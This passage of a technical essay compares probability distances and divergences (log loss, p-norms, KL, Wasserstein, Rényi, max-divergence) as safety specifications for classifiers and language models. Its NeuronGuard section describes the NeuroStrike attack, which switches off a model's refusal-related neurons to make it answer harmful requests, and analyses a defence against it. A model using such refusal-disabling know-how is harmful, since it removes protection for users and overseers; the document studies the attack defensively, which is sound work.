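No Brier score can exceed 2, whereas log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a pedestrian appears. A forecast of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) has a Brier score of 1.80, and a forecast of (0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001), which makes the pedestrian a hundred times less likely, has 1.82. Log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The Brier score is more sensitive to how a forecast spreads probability over the wrong labels. With 0.495 each on clear road and cyclist and 0.01 on pedestrian, it falls to 1.47, while log loss stays at 4.6. For more than two labels, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* notes, log loss is essentially the only proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability of the label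 that occurred. (A rule is proper if forecasting the true distribution minimises the expected loss.)

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) shows with a counterexample that the 1-norm distance is not the excess loss of any proper scoring rule. When a distance is an excess loss, the single forecast with the smallest average distance from a set of distributions has to be their mean. Suppose a classifier gives three images pedestrian probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.9, and the only other label is "no pedestrian". The mean forecast is 0.3, and its average 1-norm distance from the three is 0.8. A forecast of 0 has a smaller average distance, 0.6. So an engineer can explain a threshold on the squared 2-norm or on KL divergence as a limit on excess loss, but not a threshold on total variation.

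### The ∞-norm

An ∞-norm limit caps the change in each label's probability but not the total change. With a thousand labels, P might give 0.002 to each of the first 500 and Q might give 0.002 to each of the others. The two distributions have no label in common and their total variation is 1, but their ∞-norm distance is 0.002 and their 2-norm distance is 0.063.

With three labels, the largest change in any label's probability equals the total variation, because the three changes add up to zero and one of them must therefore balance the other two. The road-scene classifier has three labels, so the two distances have agreed in every example so far.

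The ∞-norm works well for requiring predictions to stay away from the uniform distribution. With ten labels, no probability can fall more than 0.1 below the uniform value, so a distance above 0.4 means that some label has a probability above 0.5. The prediction split between two labels has a distance just under 0.4, and the confident one has a distance of 0.81. A threshold of 0.4 therefore rejects every tie for first place and accepts every prediction with a majority label, which neither order of KL divergence could do.

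### What the norms have in common

All p-norm distances are symmetric, so the order of the two distributions does not matter. For the same reason, the distance alone does not show whether the probability assigned to a pedestrian rose or fell.

P-norm distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, so engineers can divide a limit on total change among several sources. If image compression moves a prediction by at most 0.02 and glare then moves the result by at most 0.03, the two together move it by at most 0.05. KL divergence does not satisfy the inequality, so adding the divergences of the steps does not give a limit on the total. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and then to 0.10, with "no pedestrian" as the only other label. With the earlier distribution first each time, the KL divergence is 0.14 nats for the first step and 0.09 for the second, but 0.51 for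 the whole change.

The distance between two probability distributions is at most 2 in the 1-norm, √2 in the 2-norm, and 1 in the ∞-norm and total variation. Rounding a small probability to zero barely changes these distances but can make KL divergence infinite.

The largest practical difference between p-norm distances and KL divergence is that p-norm distances don't depend on whether a label was common or rare. For example, if the undisturbed prediction is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the cyclist's probability rises by 0.0099, the p-norm distance is the same whether that probability is taken from pedestrian or from clear road.

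| Distance from the original | Taken from pedestrian | Taken from clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| 2-norm | 0.0140 | 0.0140 |
| ∞-norm and total variation | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| KL divergence, original first | 0.0367 nats | 0.00056 nats |
| KL divergence, changed first | 0.0100 nats | 0.00058 nats |

Taking the probability from pedestrian cuts that class from 0.01 to 0.0001, while taking it from clear road cuts that class from 0.90 to 0.8901. KL divergence is about 65 times larger for the pedestrian change when the original prediction is the first argument, and about 17 times larger when the changed prediction is first.

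Whether KL divergence or a p-norm distance is the better measure depends on how the car uses the output. Software that brakes when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.05 acts the same at 0.01 and 0.0001, so it loses nothing if the specification treats the two changes as equal. Software that multiplies the probability of a pedestrian by the harm from a collision would underestimate the expected harm a hundredfold, and a p-norm distance would understate this change. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, by Pinsker's inequality, but KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when total variation is small.

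### Splitting a label

Suppose the developer replaces "clear road" with ten finer labels, such as "dry clear road" and "wet clear road", each with a probability of 0.09. Under glare, each probability falls to 0.08. The ten labels together still lose 0.10, but the 2-norm of these ten changes alone is 0.032, compared with 0.10 for the single label. The largest change among the ten is 0.01.

| Undisturbed against glare | Three labels | Clear road split into ten |
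|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2-norm | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| ∞-norm | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence, undisturbed first | 0.044 nats | 0.044 nats |

The classifier fails a 2-norm limit of 0.1 with three labels and passes it with twelve, although it behaves the same on the road, so developers can pass such a test by defining more labels.

KL divergence stays the same here because the ten labels keep their proportions. If one label had started at 0.81 and the other nine at 0.01 each, a fall of 0.01 in all ten would have reduced nine of them to zero and made the divergence infinite. The 1-norm would still be 0.20, since for that the ten labels only have to move in the same direction.

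KL divergence and total variation are both f-divergences, a family of measures built from probability ratios. No f-divergence increases when someone merges labels or processes them in any other way. The squared 2-norm is a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. In *Information Measures*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove that, for three or more labels, KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only Bregman divergence that stays the same under every transformation that keeps all the information about whether P or Q was the source. Splitting a label in fixed proportions is one such transformation.

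This matters for any software that groups labels after the check. In the twelve-label version, no single label's probability changes by more than 0.06, but the combined probability of cyclist and pedestrian, which a braking rule might use, changes by 0.10. A limit on total variation also limits the change in the combined probability of any group of labels.

### Which confusions are serious

KL divergence and p-norm distances do not depend on what the labels mean. Swapping the names "cyclist" and "clear road" in both distributions would leave every distance unchanged, even though a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still brake, while one that mistakes the pedestrian for a clear road will not.

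Suppose the probability of "pedestrian" falls by 0.0099. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.0367 nats if that probability moves to "cyclist" and 0.0362 nats if it moves to "clear road", so the dangerous change, to "clear road", has a very slightly smaller divergence. The p-norm distance is the same in both cases.

Wasserstein distance can separate the two. The author first sets a cost c(i, j) for moving one unit of probability from label i to label j. The distance is then the lowest total cost of turning P into Q:

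W(P, Q) = min Σ_ij γ(i, j) c(i, j)

Here γ(i, j) is the amount of probability moved from i to j. Summing it over j must give P, and summing it over i must give Q. If every move between different labels costs 1, the result is total variation. Suppose instead that a move between pedestrian and cyclist costs 0.1, and a move between either of them and clear road costs 1. The 0.0099 of probability that the pedestrian label loses then costs 0.00099 if it moves to cyclist and 0.0099 if it moves to clear road. An author can also give a move from pedestrian to clear road a higher cost than the reverse. The result is then no longer symmetric, which matters little where one distribution is clearly the reference.

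A simpler method multiplies each label's absolute change by a weight and adds the results. This works if the concern is that some labels matter more than others, but it handles confusions between labels badly. With a weight of 10 for pedestrian and cyclist and 1 for clear road, the harmless confusion scores 0.198 and the dangerous one 0.109, because both labels in the harmless confusion have a weight of 10.

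The main difficulty with Wasserstein distance is justifying the cost table, which covers 499,500 pairs of labels for a classifier with a thousand labels. The distance also still doesn't account for rarity. With fixed costs, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts the same as one from 0.50 to 0.4901.

### SageMaker Clarify

*Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched in December 2020 to help developers find bias in data and models. The tool reports both KL divergence and p-norm distances, which it uses to compare labels in the training data rather than a model's predictions. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* defines the distributions being compared as the proportions of each observed label for two groups of people, such as younger and older loan applicants.

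AWS's *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias* uses a census dataset in which 31.4 per cent of the men and 11.4 per cent of the women have an income above $50,000. The KL divergence of the men's distribution from the women's is 0.143 nats, and the difference in rates is 0.20. AWS advises users with only two labels to rely on the difference in rates, because the distribution metrics give the same insight.

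With two labels, a p-norm distance between two groups depends only on the difference between their rates, because both probabilities change by the same amount. The 1-norm is twice the difference, the 2-norm is √2 times the difference, and the ∞-norm is equal to it. KL divergence also depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 0.60 and 0.40 differ by 0.20, as do rates of 0.201 and 0.001, but the divergence of the first group from the second is 0.08 nats in the former case and 0.89 nats in the latter.

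*Analysis Report*, the output of one user's Clarify run on clothing reviews, shows the same thing on a small scale. The share of positive reviews for sweaters and the share for skirts each differ from that for all other products by 0.0210, in opposite directions. The p-norms are practically equal, while KL divergence is 0.00121 nats for sweaters and 0.00131 for skirts. The reviews had three sentiment values, but the 2-norm in the report is always √2 times the total variation, as happens with two labels. This fits the account by Hardt and colleagues, in which the user chooses some values as "positive" and Clarify groups the rest. The metrics would then miss any difference between neutral and negative reviews, because the two would already be grouped together.

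With three labels, the metrics carry more information. AWS's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS)* compares two groups of college applicants. In the first, 40 per cent are rejected, 40 per cent waitlisted and 20 per cent accepted. In the second, the rates are 20, 10 and 70 per cent. The metric is the ∞-norm distance, which is 0.5 here because the largest difference, in acceptances, is 50 percentage points. (Statisticians normally use the name Kolmogorov-Smirnov for the largest gap between cumulative distributions.) Total variation is also 0.5, which AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* interprets as the proportion of one group's outcomes that would have to change to match the other's.

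Anyone who reimplements these metrics should divide each group's outcome counts by the group's size before subtracting. The worked formula in AWS's *Lp-norm (LP)* subtracts raw counts, although the stated maximum of √2 holds only for proportions. With counts, a group of 1,000 and a group of 100 would appear to differ even if both had the same acceptance rate. This matters more since AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, as AWS's *Clarify availability change* tells users to compute the metrics in their own code.

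Clarify comes closest to a specification when it monitors a deployed model. The user sets an acceptable range for a metric, and Clarify checks whether a 95 per cent confidence interval estimated from recent data overlaps that range. Hardt and colleagues chose this test to avoid reacting to noise in small samples. The test is also lenient, because small samples give wide intervals, which seldom fall wholly outside the range.

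### Two metrics that disagree

In *KOALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) use KL divergence and a measure related to the p-norms to detect adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier err. Their detector, KoALA, uses the features the network computes just before its final layer, rather than the predicted label distribution. It normalises these features to be positive and sum to 1, then compares the resulting vector p with a prototype c for each class. For one of the two networks they tested, the prototype is the average feature vector of the class's training images, and for the other it comes from a text description of the class.

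KoALA uses two metrics. The first is the KL divergence D(c‖p), summed over features. The second counts the features for which |c_i − p_i| exceeds a set fraction of the average difference. Li and Shoukry call the second metric L0-based because "L0" usually means the number of entries in which two vectors differ. Each metric selects the class with the nearest prototype. If both select the same class, KoALA outputs it. Otherwise, it reports an attack and gives no class.

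The paper's abstract says that KL divergence is sensitive to small shifts in many features and the L0-based count to large shifts in a few, but a figure caption says the reverse. The caption fits the formulas better, because moving one feature far from the prototype adds only about one to the count but can raise KL divergence a great deal.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, KoALA reached a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.94. Li and Shoukry count an attacked image as a success if KoALA either raises an alarm or classifies it correctly, so the recall is not a detection rate. They prove that detection is certain when the prototypes are far enough apart and some further assumptions hold. At the weaker of two attack strengths, recall was 1.0 on the 3,345 of 5,000 images that met the theorem's conditions and 0.42 on the other 1,655. With the second network, CLIP, only 510 of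 5,000 images met the conditions.

Comparisons with other pairs of metrics give some support to the idea that the two complement each other. On CIFAR-10, replacing the L0-based count with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.78. With CLIP, the same replacement made almost no difference (0.71 against 0.70), and combining all three metrics did best at 0.75. Li and Shoukry warn against reading the 0.75 as robustness. They attribute it to attacks that make the results of all three metrics more or less random, so that they seldom agree.

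## What a threshold guarantees about the chosen label and about rare outputs

For safety, an engineer who accepts a limit of 0.05 on some distance usually needs to know whether the most probable label can still change and how probable a dangerous output can become. If the distance is total variation, no event's probability can change by more than 0.05, which gives part of the answer. A limit on KL divergence is harder to interpret.

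### From KL divergence to total variation

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL limit into a limit on total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )

For the undisturbed and glare predictions, D(P‖Q) is 0.044 nats, so total variation is at most 0.148, and its actual value is 0.10. Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality holds for either order of the arguments, and an engineer who knows both divergences can use the smaller one. Guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.05 with this inequality requires a KL limit of 0.005 nats.

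The proof shows where the inequality is accurate. Let A be the set of labels to which P gives more probability than Q does, so that TV(P, Q) = P(A) − Q(A). Merging all labels into "in A" and "not in A" leaves this difference unchanged and cannot raise the KL divergence, so it is enough to consider two outcomes. Write kl(a, b) for the KL divergence between two-outcome distributions that give the first outcome probabilities a and b:

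kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

This divergence is zero when b = a and grows at the rate |b − a| / (b(1 − b)) as b moves away from a. Since b(1 − b) is at most ¼, the rate is at least 4|b − a|, and integrating from a to b shows that the divergence is at least 2(b − a)². Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

Replacing b(1 − b) with ¼ loosens the bound only slightly when both outcomes are common. For example, the divergence between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.0204 nats, which limits the total variation to at most 0.101, and its actual value is 0.100. But for an outcome with a probability of one in a million, b(1 − b) is 250,000 times smaller than ¼, and the inequality captures little of what a KL limit guarantees. We return to this below because rare outcomes are often the dangerous ones.

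At 2 nats, Pinsker's bound reaches 1, which is the largest value total variation can take, so from there on it gives no information. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − exp(−D(P‖Q)) )

*On f-Divergences* (2018) presents it as a counterpart to Pinsker's inequality, whose constant cannot be improved.

| KL divergence | Pinsker's bound on total variation | Bretagnolle–Huber bound |
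|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1 nat | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 nats | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 nats | no information | 0.997 |
| 10 nats | no information | 0.99998 |

The proof uses the sum s = Σ √(P(y)Q(y)), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no label in common. Total variation is at most √(1 − s²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since s is also the average of √(Q(y)/P(y)) under P, it is at least exp(−D(P‖Q)/2) by Jensen's inequality.

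The two bounds cross at about 1.6 nats, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) also reports. Some authors prefer the slightly weaker form TV ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−D), which is tighter than Pinsker's bound above 1.626 nats. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), which studies training language models from delayed human feedback, uses the smaller of Pinsker's bound and this weaker one. In its simulations, the combined bound always held, but it was about ten times too high at small divergences.

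The weaker form is easiest to understand through the overlap between the distributions, Σ min(P(y), Q(y)). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows that the overlap equals 1 − TV, where TV is total variation, so it is at least ½ exp(−D). When D is 10 nats, this lower bound is about 0.00002. An observer who sees one sample will therefore occasionally misjudge which distribution it came from, which is useful for proving limits on what can be learned from data. The bound is of almost no use as a safety guarantee, because a total variation of 0.99998 allows a harmful event to go from almost impossible to almost certain.

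### Why the reverse needs a minimum probability

A limit on total variation does not limit KL divergence. If P gives a label probability 0.001 and Q gives it 10⁻³⁰⁰, the total variation can be as low as 0.001 while D(P‖Q) is 0.68 nats. The divergence grows without limit as Q's probability for that label approaches zero.

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, prove a bound for the case in which every label has some minimum probability under the second distribution. With Q_min for the smallest of Q's probabilities,

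D(P‖Q) ≤ ln( 1 + 2 TV(P, Q)² / Q_min )

The derivation uses the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(y) − Q(y))²/Q(y). The average under P of ln(P/Q) is at most the logarithm of the average of P/Q, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. Replacing each Q(y) in the denominators with Q_min can only increase the sum, and gives the sum of squared differences divided by Q_min. The sum of squared differences is at most the 1-norm of P − Q times the largest absolute difference, and so at most 2 TV².

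With the glare prediction as Q, Q_min is 0.05 and the total variation is 0.10, so the bound is ln 1.4, or 0.34 nats. The true KL divergence is 0.044 nats. Sason and Verdú improve on an earlier bound by a factor of at least two, but their bound is still based on the worst case, in which the whole change falls on the least probable labels.

Smoothing gives every label a minimum probability, Q_min, but with m labels that minimum can't exceed 1/m. If a language model chooses among 100,000 tokens, Q_min is at most 0.00001, and a total variation limit of 0.05 gives a KL bound of 6.2 nats at best. A team that has verified a total variation limit for such a model therefore has to check a KL limit separately.

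### NeuronGuard

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a recent defence for language models, relies on Pinsker's inequality. It starts from evidence that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a small set of neurons. An attacker with access to the weights can switch those neurons off, as the NeuroStrike attack does. During fine-tuning, NeuronGuard repeatedly identifies the neurons that best separate harmful from harmless requests, sets them to zero, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It also adds a KL term, D(ablated‖standard), to the training loss. This term compares the model's output on a harmful request when the neurons are zeroed ("ablated") with its standard output on the same request.

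Gao and colleagues assume in their theorem that this divergence, averaged over harmful requests, is at most some number η. For a request with divergence D, Pinsker's inequality bounds the 1-norm by √(2D). Because the square root is concave, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the average 1-norm is at most √(2η). They add this to the standard model's probability of an unsafe output to bound the ablated model's probability of one.

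With η = 0.02, the bound allows the ablated model an extra 0.20 probability of an unsafe output. This is twice as much as necessary, because total variation is at most 0.10 and the probability of an unsafe output can't rise by more than the total variation.

That factor of two matters in the theorem itself. Suppose a layer has s safety neurons, an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α, and NeuronGuard has found and ablated a share ρ of them. The theorem concludes that the defence does not raise an upper bound on the attack's success rate, provided that

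η ≤ ½ ( (1 − α)^((1−ρ)s) − (1 − α)^s )²

For example, with 10 safety neurons, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the attacker's chance of exploiting at least one neuron falls from 0.65 to 0.41, and the condition requires η to be at most 0.029. With total variation instead of the 1-norm, η could be four times as large, at 0.117.

The condition becomes far stricter as the number of safety neurons grows. With 200 of them and the same α and ρ, an attacker almost certainly succeeds on at least one even if half are removed, so η would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gao and colleagues do not report a measured η, so readers cannot tell whether the condition held in their experiments. The theorem also compares only upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove that fewer attacks succeed.

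The experiments are better evidence for the KL term than the theorem is. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, NeuroStrike succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests with no defence and on 4 per cent with NeuronGuard. When Gao and colleagues kept the ablation but removed the KL term, the attack's success rate was 78 per cent.

### When the top label can change

Many systems act only on the most probable label, so an engineer may want to know how far a prediction has to move before that label changes. For a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), any smooth path to a different top label passes through a tie for the top label, so the smallest distance to such a tie is the smallest distance at which the label can change. The nearest tie is between the first two labels, because a tie between the first and third would need a larger move.

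The smallest change in total variation that produces a tie moves half of the lead, 0.15, from the first label to the second, giving (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). In general, the top label stays on top if the total variation is less than half its lead. The same holds for the ∞-norm, because a gap of 0.3 cannot close if both labels' probabilities change by less than 0.15.

For D(original‖changed), the closest tie is again (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The original prediction supplies the weights, so the task is to choose a changed prediction that maximises 0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − 2q), where q is the probability that the top two labels share. The maximum is at q = 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3, and the divergence is

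0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.051 nats

For D(changed‖original), the arithmetic average gives way to the geometric one, √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.424. The closest tie gives the first two labels probabilities in proportion to 0.424 and the third in proportion to 0.1. These add up to 0.949, so rescaling gives (0.447, 0.447, 0.105), and the divergence is −ln 0.949, or 0.053 nats. With p₁ and p₂ for the two largest probabilities, the general formula is

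−ln( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) )

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this formula for the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that includes KL divergence as the limit when α approaches 1. The paper uses the result to certify a classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the image and reports the label it outputs most often. Shifting the image by a distance r changes the distribution of the noisy image by a KL divergence of r²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the classifier cannot increase that divergence. If its label frequencies are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the top label therefore stays the same when r²/(2σ²) is below 0.053, or r is below about 0.33σ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a later paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), gives a tighter bound.

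Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation below 0.15 when the KL divergence is below 0.045 nats, which is slightly stricter than the exact limits of 0.051 and 0.053 nats.

How much protection a fixed threshold gives depends heavily on the prediction.

| Original prediction | Total variation needed for a tie | D(original‖changed) | D(changed‖original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.405 | 0.385 nats | 0.546 nats |
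| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.15 | 0.051 nats | 0.053 nats |
| (0.40, 0.38, 0.22) | 0.01 | 0.00026 nats | 0.00026 nats |

A KL limit of 0.05 nats protects the label in the first row by a wide margin and in the second by a narrow one, but does not protect the label in the third. Tightening the limit to 0.00025 nats would protect all three, but it would also forbid harmless changes to confident predictions. If only the top label matters, the specification should directly require that it not change, perhaps only for inputs where its lead exceeds a stated amount.

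For a given lead, a KL limit protects the top label more when all the other labels are improbable. In a prediction that gives 0.4 to one label and 0.1 to each of six others, the top label leads by 0.3, as it does in (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and total variation again has to reach 0.15 before the top label can change. But D(original‖changed) has to reach 0.096 nats, nearly twice as much as in the three-label case, because the runner-up starts from a lower probability.

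### How probable a rare harm can become

The most probable label often doesn't show whether a model's outputs are safe. A medical assistant that recommends a lethal dose once in a thousand answers is unacceptable, even if the harmless answer is always the most probable one. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all harmful outputs, written h for the tested distribution and q for the reference.

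Total variation limits h in the simplest way: h is at most q plus the limit. For KL divergence there is a sharper result. Merge all outputs into two groups, "harm" and "no harm". This cannot raise the divergence, so if the specification limits D(tested‖reference) to c, then

kl(h, q) ≤ c

and with the reference first, kl(q, h) ≤ c. The largest h that satisfies the inequality is the most harm that the limit allows. Nobody can improve on this value without more information about the model, because a tested distribution that keeps the original proportions within each group has a divergence of exactly kl(h, q).

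In the road scene, the undisturbed prediction assigns a pedestrian a probability of 0.01. A KL limit of 0.05 nats implies a total variation of at most 0.158, which alone would allow the pedestrian's probability to rise to 0.168. The highest probability that the KL limit itself allows is lower, at 0.078 if the reference distribution comes first in the divergence and 0.055 if the tested distribution does.

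The gap between what total variation and KL limits allow is far wider for rarer events. Suppose the reference distribution assigns a harmful output a probability of one in a million. A total variation limit of 0.01 allows that probability to rise to about 0.01, ten thousand times as high. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of 0.0002 nats guarantees the same total variation limit, but it allows a much smaller rise in the probability of harm.

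| KL limit | Harm allowed by the implied total variation limit | Harm allowed, reference first | Harm allowed, tested distribution first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 0.01 | 0.00021 | 0.000063 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| 1 nat | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.095 |
| 10 nats | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 0.76 |

When the reference comes first in the divergence, a small limit c allows a harm probability of about c, however rare harm is under the reference. The log-ratio for harm has a weight of only one in a million, so almost all of the divergence comes from the drop in the probability of harmless outputs. Even if the reference gives harm a probability of zero, the tested distribution can raise it to 1 − exp(−c).

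With the tested distribution first, each unit of probability on harm is weighted by ln(h/q), which is large when q is small. The allowed harm is therefore smaller, roughly c divided by that logarithm when c is small. But it falls slowly as q falls. Making harm a thousand times rarer in the reference, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the harm allowed by a limit of 1 nat only from 0.095 to 0.059.

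Even with this order, a threshold of 13.8 nats, which is ln(1,000,000), allows harm to become certain. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect when training an agent to cope with the worst environment within a KL limit of a nominal one. The tested environment is the first argument of the divergence. Once the limit reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability in the nominal environment, the agent has to plan as if the worst possible outcome of every action could be certain.

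### Computing the limit on harm

The largest h has no formula, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, but a computer can find it easily. Both kl(h, q) and kl(q, h) increase steadily as h rises above q, so a program can repeatedly halve an interval containing the answer until it has enough digits. Convex programming is another option when the calculation is part of a larger optimisation problem. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) uses it to turn a KL bound into a guaranteed success rate for robots in new environments.

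For a quick estimate, the argument behind Pinsker's inequality can be repeated without replacing b(1 − b) by ¼. For h above q, the divergence in either order is at least (h − q)²/(2h), which leads to

h ≤ q + √(2qc) + 2c

For q = 0.000001 and c = 0.0002, this gives 0.00042. That is about twice the exact figure when the reference distribution comes first and nearly seven times the figure when the tested distribution comes first, but far below the 0.01 that total variation allows.

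*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives a better formula for large limits when the tested distribution comes first in the divergence, h ≤ (c + ln 2)/ln(1/q). Its bounds are close to the exact values at 1 nat (0.12 against 0.095) and at 10 nats (0.77 against 0.76). At 0.0002 nats it gives 0.05, which is worse than Pinsker's bound.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also show that the two-outcome inequality holds for averages. Across many requests, the kl between the two models' average harm probabilities is at most the average KL divergence, even when what counts as harm depends on the request. This result applies directly to NeuronGuard, which assumes that the average KL divergence is at most η. Suppose the standard model produces an unsafe output for 1 per cent of harmful requests on average and η is 0.02. The bound that Gao and colleagues use allows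 the ablated model to do so for up to 21 per cent, and halving the 1-norm lowers this limit to 11 per cent. Solving kl(h, 0.01) ≤ 0.02 gives a limit of 3.6 per cent, with no further assumption about the model.

A limit on the average divergence still allows a large divergence on some requests. With an η of 0.02, one request in a hundred could have a divergence of 2 nats if all the others had none, and an attacker would look for those requests. A specification for a system under attack should limit the divergence for every request it covers.

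### Which limit to use for which danger

Suppose a specification allows the probability of a harmful output to rise from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand. The loosest total variation limit that guarantees this is 0.000099, and it restricts every other change just as tightly. The loosest KL limit is 0.000094 nats with the reference distribution first and 0.00036 nats with the tested distribution first. If two harmless outputs each have a probability of about one half, the reference-first limit allows 0.007 of probability to move between them, and the tested-first limit allows 0.013, which is over a hundred times what the total variation limit allows.

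The opposite danger is that a warning disappears. Suppose the reference distribution gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 and the KL limit is 0.05 nats. If the tested distribution is the first argument, its probability for "pedestrian" can fall to zero, because that requires a divergence of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the reference is the first argument, the probability cannot fall below about 0.000025, but that is still a four-hundredfold reduction. Keeping it above 0.005 with the reference first would require a limit of about 0.0019 nats.

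Total variation is the better choice for events that are already fairly common, and for a top label whose lead is known. Its guarantee is easy to state and requires no calculation. If the specification's writer can list the harmful outputs in advance, the simplest requirement is to cap their total probability directly, without using a distance. A limit on the distance between whole distributions is useful when nobody can list them, because it covers every possible set of outputs.

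None of these limits is good at keeping a rare harm close to its original probability. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million harm at most doubles in probability, a KL limit with the tested distribution as the first argument has to be about 0.0000004 nats. That limit would let only 0.0004 of probability move between the two common harmless outputs. Max-divergence avoids this trade-off because it limits the ratio between probabilities directly.

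## Requirements that limit the ratio between probabilities

Some specifications limit neither an average over all outputs, as KL divergence does, nor a difference in probability, as p-norms do, but the largest ratio between two probabilities of the same event. The logarithm of that ratio is the max-divergence, which *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) defines as

D_∞(P‖Q) = max_S ln( P(S) / Q(S) )

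where S runs over the events that are possible under P. An engineer only has to examine single outputs, since the ratio for a group of outputs lies between the smallest and largest ratios within the group.

If D_∞(P‖Q) is at most ε, then P(S) is at most e^ε times Q(S) for every event S. If P is the tested distribution, Q is the reference and ε is ln 2 (0.693 nats), an event with a reference probability of one in a million can have a tested probability of at most two in a million. The cap still allows large changes in the probabilities of common outputs. If two harmless outputs each have a reference probability of about one half, almost all of one output's probability can shift to the other, far more than the equivalent KL limit allows.

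The order of the arguments matters here too. Glare raised the probability of a pedestrian from 0.01 to 0.05, so with the glare prediction first, the max-divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. With the undisturbed prediction first, it is 0.12 nats, which comes from the fall in the probability of "clear road". A cap with the tested distribution first limits how much the probability of a harmful output can rise, but allows the probability of a warning to fall to zero. With the reference first, a cap of ln 2 keeps the pedestrian's probability at 0.005 or above.

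### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergences connect KL divergence to max-divergence through a parameter α, called the order:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_y P(y) ( P(y)/Q(y) )^(α−1)

Rényi divergence raises the ratio between two probabilities to a power set by a parameter α before averaging, which gives large ratios more influence. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1 and max-divergence as α approaches infinity, and it never decreases as α increases.

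For orders α above 1, *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) shows that if D_α(tested‖reference) is at most ε, an event with reference probability q has a tested probability of at most (e^ε q)^((α−1)/α). The last column of the table applies this bound to a one-in-a-million harm. At order 1 the exponent is zero, so the bound is 1 for every event. The first row therefore uses the two-outcome calculation behind the earlier harm table.

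| Order α | Glare prediction from undisturbed | Harm allowed by a limit of ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.063 nats | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 1.28 nats | 0.0000074 |
| ∞ (max-divergence) | 1.61 nats | 0.000002 |

Most of the protection against rare harms arrives well before the order becomes infinite, which matters for mechanisms whose max-divergence is infinite.

### Treating similar people similarly

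Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose a fairness requirement for classifiers that assign each person a distribution over outcomes, such as the probabilities of receiving or not receiving a loan. Someone first has to supply a number d(x, y) for every pair of people, which says how different they are for the task at hand. The classifier M is fair if, for every pair,

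D( M(x), M(y) ) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For D, Dwork and colleagues offer either total variation or a symmetric form of max-divergence, which computes the divergence in both orders and takes the larger value. They suggest that max-divergence may be better because total variation never exceeds 1, so its users must scale d to represent every difference between people within the range from 0 to 1. With max-divergence, d can be far above 1 for very different people, and it then constrains their outcomes only weakly.

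Limiting the ratio also protects access to rare benefits. Suppose two students differ by d = 0.1 and a college awards a scholarship to very few applicants. Under a total variation limit, the college may give one student a 5 per cent chance and the other none. Under the ratio limit, the second student's chance must be at least 0.05 × e^(−0.1), or about 4.5 per cent. The ratio limit also bounds total variation. Dwork and colleagues show that total variation is at most 1 − exp(−D_∞), which is 0.095 here.

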